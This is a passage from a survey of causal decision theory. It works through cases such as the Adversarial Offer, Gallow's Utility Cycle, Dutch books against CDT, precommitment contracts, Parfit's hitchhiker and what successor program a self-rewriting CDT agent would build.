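| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Leave, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Leave, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet is worth taking for anyone more than 75% confident in the forecast, so the agent expects to take it. If c is the agent's probability that the predictor forecast pressing, then leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 − 2c and pressing is worth −0.5, so pressing is better whenever c is above 0.5. Ahmed concludes that CDT will lead such an agent to press, bet and lose $0.50 for certain, when it could have lost nothing by leaving the button alone and refusing the bet.

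Schwarz asks whether c is the agent's probability before it deliberates or afterwards. An agent might start at 0.7, but as it comes to expect that it will leave the button alone, it also comes to expect that the predictor foresaw this. If she can foresee even how an undecided agent will end up acting, the first choice seems to have three equilibria:

- The agent is sure that it will press, and expects −$0.50.
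- The agent is sure that it will leave the button alone, and expects $0.50.
- The agent is evenly undecided, and expects $0.

Best-equilibrium CDT requires the agent to leave the button alone, wherever it starts deliberating, so it never takes the sure loss. Permissive CDT may allow it to settle on pressing, though Schwarz doubts whether the agent would still have trusted the forecast if it had left the button alone.

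The agent would also have chosen the bet in advance. If it could choose a complete plan, its only equilibrium would be indecision between "press and bet" and "leave and bet", which both include betting. Ahmed had expected it to reject both plans, since each does worse than another plan in both columns. Psycho Insurance is therefore a reason to prefer one version of CDT to another, not a refutation of them all. The Adversarial Offer is harder to answer because best-equilibrium CDT has no equilibrium to recommend in that case.

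### Can the seller predict the buyer?

The seller needs little accuracy to exploit a CDT agent, which weakens a causalist's possible objection that nobody could predict the agent well enough. If she is right with probability ½ + ε about which box the buyer takes, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she predicts he won't take. With 55% accuracy, for example, she might use $2.10. The buyer thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.05, so he pays his dollar, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95, on average. This works for any ε above zero, so the buyer is safe only if he is completely unpredictable.

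Few people are unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the sale to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program is easier to predict than any person, because a seller who has its code can run it to see what it will choose. If following CDT required being unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

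Neal (2026) gives a more careful defence in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that a predictor could stage a real Newcomb's problem by sorting people into categories and noting how each category tends to choose. In that case, he thinks, CDT is right to recommend two boxes. But he doubts that anyone could do the same for problems in which each tentative decision makes another option look better.

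Neal's example is a version of Newcomb Insurance with a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. When a hidden timer runs out, the participant takes the number of boxes shown. Someone who uses CDT to choose among complete plans keeps pressing the button, because whichever number is showing, the other soon looks better. The result depends on the exact moment of the last press, which can be affected by things like a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that unstable reasoning is a way of randomising, and that a rule against randomising therefore amounts to a rule against using CDT. He suggests that the argument might extend to the Adversarial Offer, but leaves the question open.

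If it does extend, a buyer who keeps switching between B1 and B2 forces the seller to guess and gains $0.50 on average. There are two reasons to doubt this. The seller gains from even a slight bias in the buyer's final choice, and the rock-paper-scissors results suggest that people have such biases even when they try to be unpredictable. Neal's argument also depends on distractions that affect people, whereas a program running on reliable hardware may always stop at the same point.

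Neal allows that a predictor could foresee such choices by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether he is the simulation, and if he is, his choice causes the forecast. Neal argues that CDT would then recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and taking one box and backing the forecast in Newcomb Insurance.

This doesn't help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the simulation is perfect and he is sure that he and his copy will both choose B1. If he is the real buyer, the money is in B2. If he is the simulation, choosing B2 would put the money in B1, which the real buyer is about to take. Either way, he would rather choose B2. If he were sure that both would decline, he would rather buy, since he would gain $2 if he were real and lose nothing if he were simulated. None of the three choices is stable, just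 as without a simulation.

### Coins and indecision

If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin, and the seller could not foresee how it would land, her forecast would be right only half the time and he would gain $0.50 on average. But a standard CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing the coin, because the toss is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't exceed the value of the better box. The agent is willing to toss only when the boxes are exactly tied, and an extra cent in B1 may be enough to remove the tie. Even when the boxes are tied, it may choose some other way, such as alphabetically.

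Ahmed makes a similar complaint using Death in Damascus. In his version, the man has a magic coin that sends him to one city or the other, and Death can foresee neither the toss nor its result. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin, and even pay for it, because it gives him a 50% chance of escaping Death, who would otherwise reliably find him. Under CDT, he should instead go to whichever city he thinks is safer or, if he deliberates until he is evenly undecided, be indifferent between the two cities and the coin.

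Solomon finds indifference reasonable. If the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is already either 0 or 1, depending on what is in the book, but he doesn't know which. Tossing the coin makes it one half, which is as likely to raise his chance of dying as to lower it. This won't persuade anyone who thinks it matters that half the coin-tossers live and nearly everyone else dies.

The seller can also punish randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer have her watch the buyer and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose about $1, so he doesn't, and the original problem returns. They think that seeing whether someone is randomising is no less realistic than predicting his choice. If she instead emptied the boxes whenever she forecast a toss, her scheme might fail, because a buyer who suspected that she had forecast one would think both boxes were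 probably empty, and CDT would tell him to keep his dollar. They also describe a seller who relies on forecasts alone but raises the prizes enough that, despite this suspicion, one box still looks worth more than $1.

Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't settle the matter either. If the buyer is sure he will take one box, he expects to do better with the other, and if he is sure he will decline, he expects to gain by buying either. Tossing a fair and unpredictable coin is ratifiable when one is available. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she foresees a toss, a buyer who is sure he will toss expects to pay for an empty box and would rather decline, so again no option is ratifiable.

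Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer value the boxes by what the buyer believes before he deliberates. Since neither buying nor declining is ratifiable, Schwarz thinks the buyer should stay undecided between the boxes. If the seller can foresee this indecision but not which box the buyer will end up with, the buyer expects a profit. He therefore refuses to pay on Monday, and he does better than an evidential agent, who gets nothing.

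This answer changes the case, since Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the seller is right 75% of the time about what the buyer finally does. Schwarz considers that version too. An undecided buyer then expects to lose $0.25, although each box, as an option, looks worth at least $0.50. No state of mind is stable, not even indecision. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right here, and finds declining intuitively better. He can also understand the view that the norms of rationality neither require nor forbid any option. In that case, an agent that expects to buy a box anyway should pay the $0.20, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad that would be.

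His reply answers the charge that CDT requires the loss. But it gives the buyer no guidance on Tuesday, and the theory of equilibria doesn't explain why declining should be better.

### More cautious buyers

Solomon argues that risk aversion explains the appeal of the envelope in Spencer's second room. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for a quarter of its size. With a 90% reliable predictor, a risk-averse CDT agent that deliberates to equilibrium is indifferent among the three options but about 85% sure of taking the envelope. An agent that is sure of taking it would enter the second room, as Spencer's principle requires.

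Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, but the same method applies to it. If f is the probability that a box is full, buying it is worth

−1 + 3 × r(f)

When f is one half and r(p) = p², this comes to −$0.25, so the buyer declines. But as he leans towards declining, he comes to think that both boxes are probably full, and buying looks better again. If the seller's mistakes are spread evenly, buying and declining have equal value when he is only about 5% likely to decline. A more risk-averse buyer would be likelier to decline, so the defence depends heavily on how risk-averse he is.

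Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can use Solomon's diagnosis to dismiss the intuition in favour of the envelope. Solomon admits that the diagnosis doesn't explain away the intuition against settling for $35 in the first room as easily.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another form of caution, in which the buyer considers a set of probability assignments to the forecasts instead of a single one and judges each option by the assignment that makes it look worst. The set could include one assignment on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is. If the worst assignment for each box makes it 75% likely to be empty, buying either is worth −$0.25, so he declines and has no reason to pay on Monday. An agent following this rule still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better on every assignment.

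The drawback is that he turns down both of two nearly opposite bets. At least one of the boxes is full, so an agent that has a single probability assignment and maximises expected utility cannot refuse both. Some philosophers think that a rational agent must accept one of two such bets, while Seamus Bradley argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not.

Self-knowledge also creates a difficulty for this defence. Once the buyer is sure that he will decline, he should think that the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes. The pessimistic assignments that justified declining then no longer fit what he knows, and buying looks good again. The defence works only if he can follow the rule without inferring from it that both boxes are probably full.

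### Side bets on one's own act

In his forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Abram Demski applies a similar idea to Death in Damascus with a perfect predictor. As part of choosing a city, the man may buy a bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if he survives. If he is evenly undecided, he has a 50% chance of surviving according to CDT, so the bet looks worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 units. As soon as he has acted, someone offers him 0.5 units in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now certain that he will die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out whatever happens, so he loses 0.5 units overall, having paid 1 and received 0.5.

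He can foresee all of this and will still buy the first bet, because the second will be offered whether or not he buys the first. Buying the first bet now still adds 0.5 to whatever he will get. Schwarz's reply to Newcomb Insurance, that an agent controls only its present act, applies here too.

Demski concludes that an agent's causal and evidential expectations should agree for any act it has a nonzero probability of performing. He takes this as a constraint on counterfactuals, which would have to reflect logical as well as physical connections. The amount an agent can lose when the expectations disagree shrinks with the probability of the act, so it can lose almost nothing when the act is very unlikely.

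A commenter on the post objected that adding a bet can change the decision, giving the example of an agent like the robot that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. If a bet makes turning right the best act, turning right is no longer evidence of damage, so there is no disagreement left to exploit. Demski answered that the bets could be too small to affect the choice, and sketched a scheme that takes less than a millionth of a unit from the agent. Strictly, any certain loss makes a Dutch book, but Demski was unsure how much weight such arguments should have. He has since replaced this version with a more general one.

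### Is a sure loss irrational?

Dutch book arguments usually assume that the bookmaker has no information the agent lacks, because a loss to someone better informed may show only that they knew more. This seller, however, knows her own forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer remove this advantage by having a third person make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. The seller then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does, but she still profits.

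Other causalists may deny that Dutch books test rationality at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books. Since CDT is a refinement of expected utility theory, they find it odd to accept Dutch book arguments for that theory but not beyond it. A causalist who accepts expected utility on other grounds, such as Joyce's representation theorem, can avoid this objection. Spencer also thinks that a perfectly rational agent can be exploited over time, so he relies on his principle about guaranteed amounts instead.

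It is harder to dismiss the cases as outside CDT's scope, because they closely resemble Newcomb's problem, which causalists count in their theory's favour. Even if CDT were never meant for predictable agents, such agents, including computer programs, would still need a theory to follow.

Doubts about choices made over time don't apply to Tuesday's sale on its own. A CDT agent that kept to the plan it would have made on Monday would save the $0.20. But if the sale were the only choice it ever faced, it would still buy a box and, as soon as it had paid, expect to lose $0.25.

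## Will the agent pay to change a choice it has just made?

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays on Monday to avoid a choice on Tuesday. In Gallow's Utility Cycle, the agent picks an option for free, then pays to swap it for another that it could have picked for free.

The agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has forecast which box it will end up with. She put nothing in that box, $100 in the next box in the cycle A → B → C → A, and a demand for $100 in the remaining box. Whichever box the agent takes, the predictor is right with probability 0.8, and each of the two possible mistakes has probability 0.1.

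| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Every box is worth $0 under EDT (0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100), so an evidential agent is indifferent between them. Under CDT, the values depend on what the agent expects to do. If a, b and c are its probabilities of taking each box, the predictor forecast A with probability 0.1 + 0.7a, B with probability 0.1 + 0.7b, and C with probability 0.1 + 0.7c. The payoffs in the table then make A worth $70 × (c − b), B worth $70 × (a − c), and C worth $70 × (b − a).

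An agent that is evenly undecided values all three at zero. An agent sure of taking A would rather have B.

Now take C off the menu. B pays $100 more than A if the forecast was A or B, and $200 less if it was C. The predictor may still have forecast C by mistake, and the chance of that is 0.1 whether the agent takes A or B. So

U(B) − U(A) = 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70

The comparison doesn't depend on the agent's leanings, so B stays better however long it deliberates. By the same calculation, C is worth $70 more than B when A is unavailable, and A is worth $70 more than C when B is unavailable.

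Gallow's argument therefore needs only a weak part of CDT, which he calls Minimal CDT. It requires an agent choosing between two options to take one if that option would have the higher causal expected utility whichever she chose. Many causalists, including Gallow, accept Minimal CDT but reject the standard theory because of cases like the Psychopath Button.

### Sixty dollars to swap

Suppose an assistant fetches the box. The agent asks for A, and the assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, adding that C is no longer available. B is worth $70 more than A, so the agent pays. If it had asked for B, the assistant would have offered C, and if it had asked for C, he would have offered A, and the agent would have paid in either case. It ends up $60 poorer with a box worth nothing on average, though it could have asked for that box at the start and refused the swap.

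Knowing about the offers in advance doesn't help. A sophisticated agent usually protects itself by avoiding choices that its later self would handle badly, but here its later self would change any first pick.

Gallow considers only one swap, but the same arithmetic applies to several. Suppose the agent knows that the assistant will make three successive offers, and the forecast is of the box it finally keeps. It will accept the last offer whichever box it is holding. At the second offer, it is therefore deciding whether to pay another $60 to end up one box further round the cycle, with a box worth $70 more. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so the agent accepts all three, pays $180 and gets back the box it originally asked for.

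Gallow's agent resembles the classic victim in *Money-Pump Arguments*, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such arguments normally show that something is wrong with the victim's preferences, but this agent's preferences are ordinary, since it only wants more money. It ranks the boxes in a circle because its beliefs about their contents depend on which boxes it can take.

### Two principles about menus

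In an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner choosing between steak and chicken picks the steak. When the waiter mentions that there is also fish, the diner says that in that case he'll have the chicken. He violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an irrelevant option to a menu can't make an impermissible choice permissible. CDT seems to violate it too. If CDT permits the agent to take any box when all three are available, it permits a box that it forbids when the only options are that box and the next.

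The other principle, which Gallow calls normal-form extensive-form equivalence, connects a single choice with the same choice made in stages. If an agent may pass over X when X, Y and Z are all available, then it may pass over X when doing so leads to a choice between Y and Z. Gallow restricts the principle to agents that are certain to stay rational, keep their desires and learn nothing unexpected.

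The principle gives the wrong answer in at least one of two decision trees. In the first, the agent either takes box A or goes on to choose between B and C. It knows that it would then take C, so it is really choosing between A and C, and it must take A. In the second, it either takes B or goes on to choose between A and C. It knows that it would then take A, so it must take B. When all three boxes are available at once, the agent either may take B or may not. If it may, then it may pass over A, and the principle wrongly allows it to pass over A in the first tree. If it may not, then it may pass over B, and the principle wrongly allows it to pass over B in the second.

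Pay or A combines the two trees. The agent can pay $60 to face the second tree, or pay nothing and face the first. It foresees that it will end up with B if it pays and A if it doesn't. This is the same choice as in the assistant's offer, so it pays. But all three boxes are available in both trees, so the $60 changes only the order in which they come up. If the agent kept its money, refused A and then took B, it would have the same box and $60 more.

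### Is the third box irrelevant?

Gallow first replies that causalists can keep both principles because neither applies here. Suppose a guest at his boss's house wants to seem neither drunken nor prim. He would choose soda over beer, but beer if whiskey were also available. This is consistent, because the whiskey changes what his boss would infer from his choosing beer, so he no longer faces the same choice between soda and beer.

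To apply this idea to the boxes, Gallow needs a test for when a smaller choice is really part of a larger one (a subdecision). A natural test is that, in both choices, each option has the same value in each state and provides the same evidence about the states. The drinks fail this test but the boxes pass it, so CDT still violates the principles.

If the agent had to be as likely to choose each option in the smaller choice as in the larger, the smaller would almost never count as part of the larger, and the principles would forbid nothing. The probabilities of A and B add up to 1 in the smaller choice, but in the larger they do so only when C has no chance of being chosen. Gallow also rejects requiring the forecasts to have the same probabilities in both choices, because those probabilities shift as the agent makes up its mind, and it would be strange if an agent could exchange one decision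 for another just by thinking about it.

Gallow's own test adds that the smaller choice is not part of the larger one if the added options form a cycle of pairwise preferences with the old ones. Adding C to A and B creates such a cycle, because A is better than C and C is better than B. Gallow takes that chain to be a new reason for preferring A to B, so C is not irrelevant.

The condition looks ad hoc, since it suspends the principles in exactly the kind of case that causes trouble for the theory. But it doesn't cover every problem case. In Gallow's Fortunate Prediction, two identical boxes, F and F\*, each hold $50 if an 80% reliable predictor forecast either of them, and a third box, G, holds $60 if she forecast G. If an agent starts out evenly undecided among the three boxes, it values F at $30 and G at $24. Without F\*, it values F at $25 and G at $30. Adding a duplicate of F has made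 F the better choice, and no cycle is involved.

Gallow counts this against orthodox CDT, but it only affects an agent that settles on whichever option its starting beliefs lead to. Taking F and taking G are both ratifiable, with or without the duplicate. Permissive CDT therefore allows either option on both menus, and best-equilibrium CDT requires G on both.

Gallow also shows that his own theory satisfies Minimal CDT and, given his test, both principles. The theory compares two options by how much better each would look than the other to an agent sure of choosing it. This difference is $70 for B against A and −$70 for A against B. When such preferences form a cycle, the theory excludes some of them, so an agent who follows it is indifferent among the three boxes. But the theory still requires the agent to pay the assistant, because only two boxes are left by then.

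### Why the usual answer fails

When one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, the two-boxers answer that the predictor gave them less to choose from. Gallow thinks causalists can't explain the $60 this way, because an agent that was indifferent between any two boxes would never pay to swap, and so would do better with the same money in the same places.

Schwarz disagrees, and compares two agents who both ask for A when the predictor is infallible. The predictor foresaw that the evidential agent would keep A, so A is empty and B holds $100. She foresaw that the causal agent would swap A for B, so A holds a bill for $100 and B is empty. When the assistant makes his offer, the causal agent will lose $100 by keeping A or $60 by swapping, while the evidential agent will get nothing by keeping A or gain $40 by swapping. The causal agent therefore takes the smaller loss and the evidential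 agent turns down a $40 gain, much as in Newcomb's problem.

That comparison pairs the agents by the box they ask for first, but they can instead be paired by the box they end up with. A causal agent that swaps A for B and an evidential agent that asks for B and keeps it have the same forecast and identical boxes, and the evidential agent leaves with $60 more. Agents can't be paired this way in Newcomb's problem, because the million is there for one group and missing for the other. Schwarz grants that causal agents don't, strictly speaking, have worse options when they first pick a box. He has explained why it makes sense to pay once the agent is holding A, but he still needs to defend the loss over the two choices together.

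### A tragedy of the commons?

Gallow's defence is that when an agent can't bind its later self, the results of a series of its choices don't show whether it is rational. Its successive selves are like separate people who can't coordinate, and such people can ruin a shared pasture even if each acts rationally.

He cites *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), in which Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. If she takes infinitely many, she loses the Garden of Eden. Taking each piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does with the others, so she takes them all if her present choice doesn't influence the later ones. The paper concludes that agents like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

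Schwarz objected to the comparison on the grounds that no tragedy of the commons can arise among people who care only about the total good. A case from Arntzenius and colleagues suggests otherwise. They replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, one for each piece, who care only about her interests. Each should still recommend taking the piece, and Eve is still expelled. But this example requires infinitely many choices, while Utility Cycle has two.

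Gallow needs only a more ordinary failure of coordination. To switch from "ask for A, then swap" to "ask for B, then keep it", the agent has to change both acts. If it changes only the first, it asks for B and swaps that for C. If it changes only the second, it keeps a box that probably contains a bill. Neither the earlier self nor the later one can reach the better pair alone. Causalists already use this argument from present control for Newcomb Insurance. But "commons" is a misleading name, because neither self gains at the other's expense.

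Gallow adds that agents able to bind their later selves would avoid the loss. This is true of an agent that can settle both acts at once, since asking for B and keeping it pays $60 more than swapping A for B whatever the forecast was, but not of an agent that can bind only the second act. Schwarz considers a causal agent that can decide about the swap before picking a box, but after an infallible predictor has made her forecast. If she foresaw a swap, the agent's box will hold the bill and the next will be empty. If she foresaw no swap, its box will be empty and the next will hold $100. Paying $60 for the next box is better by $40 either way, so the agent would bind itself to swap.

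Causalists often point out that evidential agents do predictably worse in some sequences, as in Weatherson's case. Gallow accepts that anyone who uses this defence to excuse the $60 can't then use such a sequence as an argument against EDT. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, formulates the excuse as a Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves.

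One of Meacham's examples, taken from Frank Arntzenius, concerns ten baseball games that the Yankees each have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential agent then always backs the Red Sox, because that bet has both the larger win and the smaller loss, and it expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcement, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7. But an evidential agent that could bind itself beforehand would also back the Yankees. Under the Binding Principle, its loss is therefore excusable. The causal agent's smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem are not excusable under the principle if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because the agent could not have bound itself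 in time. Causalists who adopt the principle therefore lose some of their best replies to the one-boxers, and Meacham thinks that everyone should reject it.

### Does the agent abandon its plan?

In September 2021 Gallow put the swap case to Schwarz in the comments on Schwarz's post about dynamic consistency. Every plan that includes a swap does worse than the plan of asking for the final box and keeping it, so the agent may choose only plans without a swap. But CDT requires a swap at the second stage. Gallow concluded that the case violates DC3 (a choosable plan remains choosable as the agent carries it out) and DC4. It also seemed to violate the weaker principle that there is at least one plan the agent may both choose and carry out.

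Schwarz replied that no plan here is choosable, so DC3 and DC4 do not apply. An agent that is sure it will ask for A and keep it would prefer to ask for B and keep that. It can rationally only stay undecided among the three plans without a swap until some process below the level of reasons picks one, and it then performs a plan it never chose. Gallow proposed counting a plan as permissible if the agent may either choose it or end up performing it in this way. Schwarz agreed that DC3 appears to fail on that reading.

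Schwarz isn't very troubled by this. The same thing happens in one version of Psycho Insurance, and in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)* he says the real worry would be a theory that ranked one plan as the best and then required the agent to depart from it. In his later discussion of Utility Cycle, he adds that the agent has already acted irrationally by the time it swaps. He argues that the first choice has no equilibrium, not even indecision, for an agent that knows it will swap.

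This last claim seems to rest on an error. Schwarz values indecision by the outcomes it leads to, and gives the agent −$160 if the predictor foresees its pick. But if the predictor foresees that the agent will ask for A and swap it for B, the agent finds B empty and loses only the $60 fee, as his own table of plans shows. Being evenly undecided is then worth −$60. Each box, as an option, is also worth −$60, the average of −$60, $40 and −$160. The agent therefore has no reason to leave this state, and can arrive at the swap without making a mistake.

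Schwarz also suggested that the agent learns something between the two stages. It couldn't foresee how its indecision would end, so it gets unexpected news when it finds out which box it has asked for, and the consistency principles exclude such news. He admitted it was odd that this information mattered so much, since the agent will swap whichever box it has asked for. His later argument about binding counts against this explanation. If the agent should already want to swap before it knows which box it will pick, then learning which one can't explain why it changes its mind. The agent rejects swapping when it controls both acts, but pays to swap when it controls only the second.

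## What commitments would the agent make, and what successor would it build?

Under CDT, the commitments an agent would make depend on when it can make them. An example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Before the predictor examines it, the agent expects to take both boxes and expects her to foresee this, so it values the game at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. If it binds itself to take only the opaque box, she will probably foresee that instead, and the game is worth $990,000. The commitment causes this difference, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to make it. Once she has filled the opaque box or left it empty, the same commitment can't change what is in it and would cost the agent the $1,000 in the other box, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

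### Commitments that work

CDT favours a commitment only if making it would cause something good. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two pledges. The first, which takes effect before the forecast, binds the agent to take one box. The second binds it not to smoke, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A CDT agent readily makes the first pledge but refuses the second, because giving up smoking would not remove the lesion.

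A commitment made before the forecast helps only if it affects the information the predictor uses. Suppose a predictor forecasts a participant's choice from his age and occupation. If the participant privately resolves on the way to the experiment to take one box, he changes neither, so the resolution earns him nothing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the predictor uses the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends taking both boxes at every point after birth.

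People can easily confuse making a commitment with acting as if they had made one. Schwarz recalls in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that many one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, although EDT recommends taking both in that case. They argued that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to put the million there. Schwarz accepts this argument for people who know about the game before the prediction, but someone who first hears of it afterwards has missed the chance to influence the prediction.

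### A contract with a small fine

In Everitt and colleagues' Newcomb with Precommitment problem, the agent can pay $300,000 before the forecast to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs, the predictor is certain to forecast that it will take only one box. Without the contract, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the model assigns a probability of one half to the opaque box being full.

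| | Causal value | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The fine only has to exceed the $1,000 in the second box. Once the agent has signed, CDT itself recommends taking one box, so the agent never pays the fine.

The figure of $501,000 understates the causal agent's reason to sign because it relies on the model's even odds. The agent knows that without the contract it will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee this, so refusing is worth only $11,000. On the published figures, the agent would pay any fee below $499,000 to sign, but if it used its self-knowledge, it would pay any fee below $989,000. At a fee of $600,000, an agent relying on the published figures would refuse and collect $11,000 on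 average, while one that signed would keep $400,000.

The agent is again paying to have fewer options, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts against CDT.

### Wanting to be bound, then wanting to be free

In Derek Parfit's thought experiment, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city for $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is right 99% of the time, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A hitchhiker who follows CDT has nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

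If the driver is wrong 1% of the time, both about hitchhikers who will pay and about those who won't, a hitchhiker who won't pay can expect to lose $990,000. One who has bound herself to pay can expect to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. She would therefore pay up to $979,010 in the desert to be bound, and up to $1,000 to be released once she reaches the city.

EDT doesn't help her, because once she is in the city, learning that she kept the $1,000 is better news than learning that she paid it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that her problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates that a causal or evidential agent facing that version can expect $11,000, or $990,010 if it first binds itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees the million. The last $10 of that comes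 from the 1% chance that the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, in which case the agent takes the $1,000.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a large prize to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness but no lasting harm, and the winner receives the money before it is time to drink. By then there is no reason to drink it, and someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention at midnight. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, argues that the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem both show that a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

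A contract like the one in Newcomb with Precommitment leaves the later self free to decide but changes what it stands to gain. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use "binding" to mean something stronger. As Schwarz explains it, the agent turns its later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Schwarz therefore thinks a rational agent might end up taking one box, although no agent could rationally decide to.

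### Rewriting the rule

An agent that expects to meet many predictors could commit to each act separately, but a program that can edit its own code could make all those commitments at once. *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes free access to one's own source code as an easy way to precommit. It argues that an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take only one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem.

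Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which rule such a program would adopt. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between a CDT agent and its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself in the morning, someone copies it at noon, each copy can rewrite itself in the afternoon, and the two play in the evening.

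In the morning, the agent's code determines what both players will do. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it installs a rule of cooperating with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. By the afternoon, each copy controls only its own code. If a copy thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, a rule of cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and a rule of defecting has an expected payoff of 2p + 1. CDT now recommends leaving the code alone, though the agent's goals haven't changed and it has learned nothing unexpected.

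The agent would still rewrite itself if the copies were imperfect. If the players act alike only 90% of the time, a morning rewrite to cooperate has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while keeping CDT has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The morning agent values cooperation only for its payoff. If its new code could tell the original from the copy, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, it would have the copy cooperate and the original defect, for a payoff of 3.

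Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself at some moment would install a rule that always chooses whatever would have been best according to causal counterfactuals fixed at that moment. This follows from treating the rewrite as an act. Let t₀ be the moment of rewriting, let K range over the states that the rewrite can't affect, and let P₀ be the agent's probabilities at t₀. Writing a program π is then worth

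U(π) = Σ_K P₀(K) × V(π, K)

Son-of-CDT is the program that maximises this sum. It treats as fixed only what the agent could no longer affect at t₀, whereas a CDT agent that decides afresh later also treats as fixed whatever has been settled since t₀, including a predictor's recent reading of its code.

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the rule makes Son-of-CDT take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself, and both boxes if she examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor that agent would write. Let p be the original agent's probability, at t₀, that a predictor who has already examined it has put the million in the box.

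| Successor | Predictor read the agent before t₀ | Predictor reads the successor after t₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | 1,000,000p | $990,000 |
| Always takes both | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | $990,000 |

By the original agent's standards, Son-of-CDT is at least as good as either alternative against both predictors. But the early predictor can follow the same reasoning and foresee that the successor will take both boxes against her, so p is only 0.01 and the successor collects $11,000 on average. An agent following functional decision theory would take one box against either predictor and collect $990,000 on average, because it treats an accurate forecast as depending on what its code outputs, no matter when the predictor made the forecast. A CDT agent would not install functional decision theory, because it treats the early predictor's forecast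 as already fixed.

The two rules would lead to the same behavior if the successor couldn't tell when the predictor read its code. If w is the probability that she read it after t₀, taking one box gains $979,000 with probability w and loses $1,000 otherwise, so it is better whenever w is above 1/980. A predictor who read the code earlier would foresee this too and fill the box. The CDT agent would still rather build a successor that knows the date, because it calculates that its choice between the two successors doesn't affect whether the million is there, and the one that knows the date could earn another $1,000.

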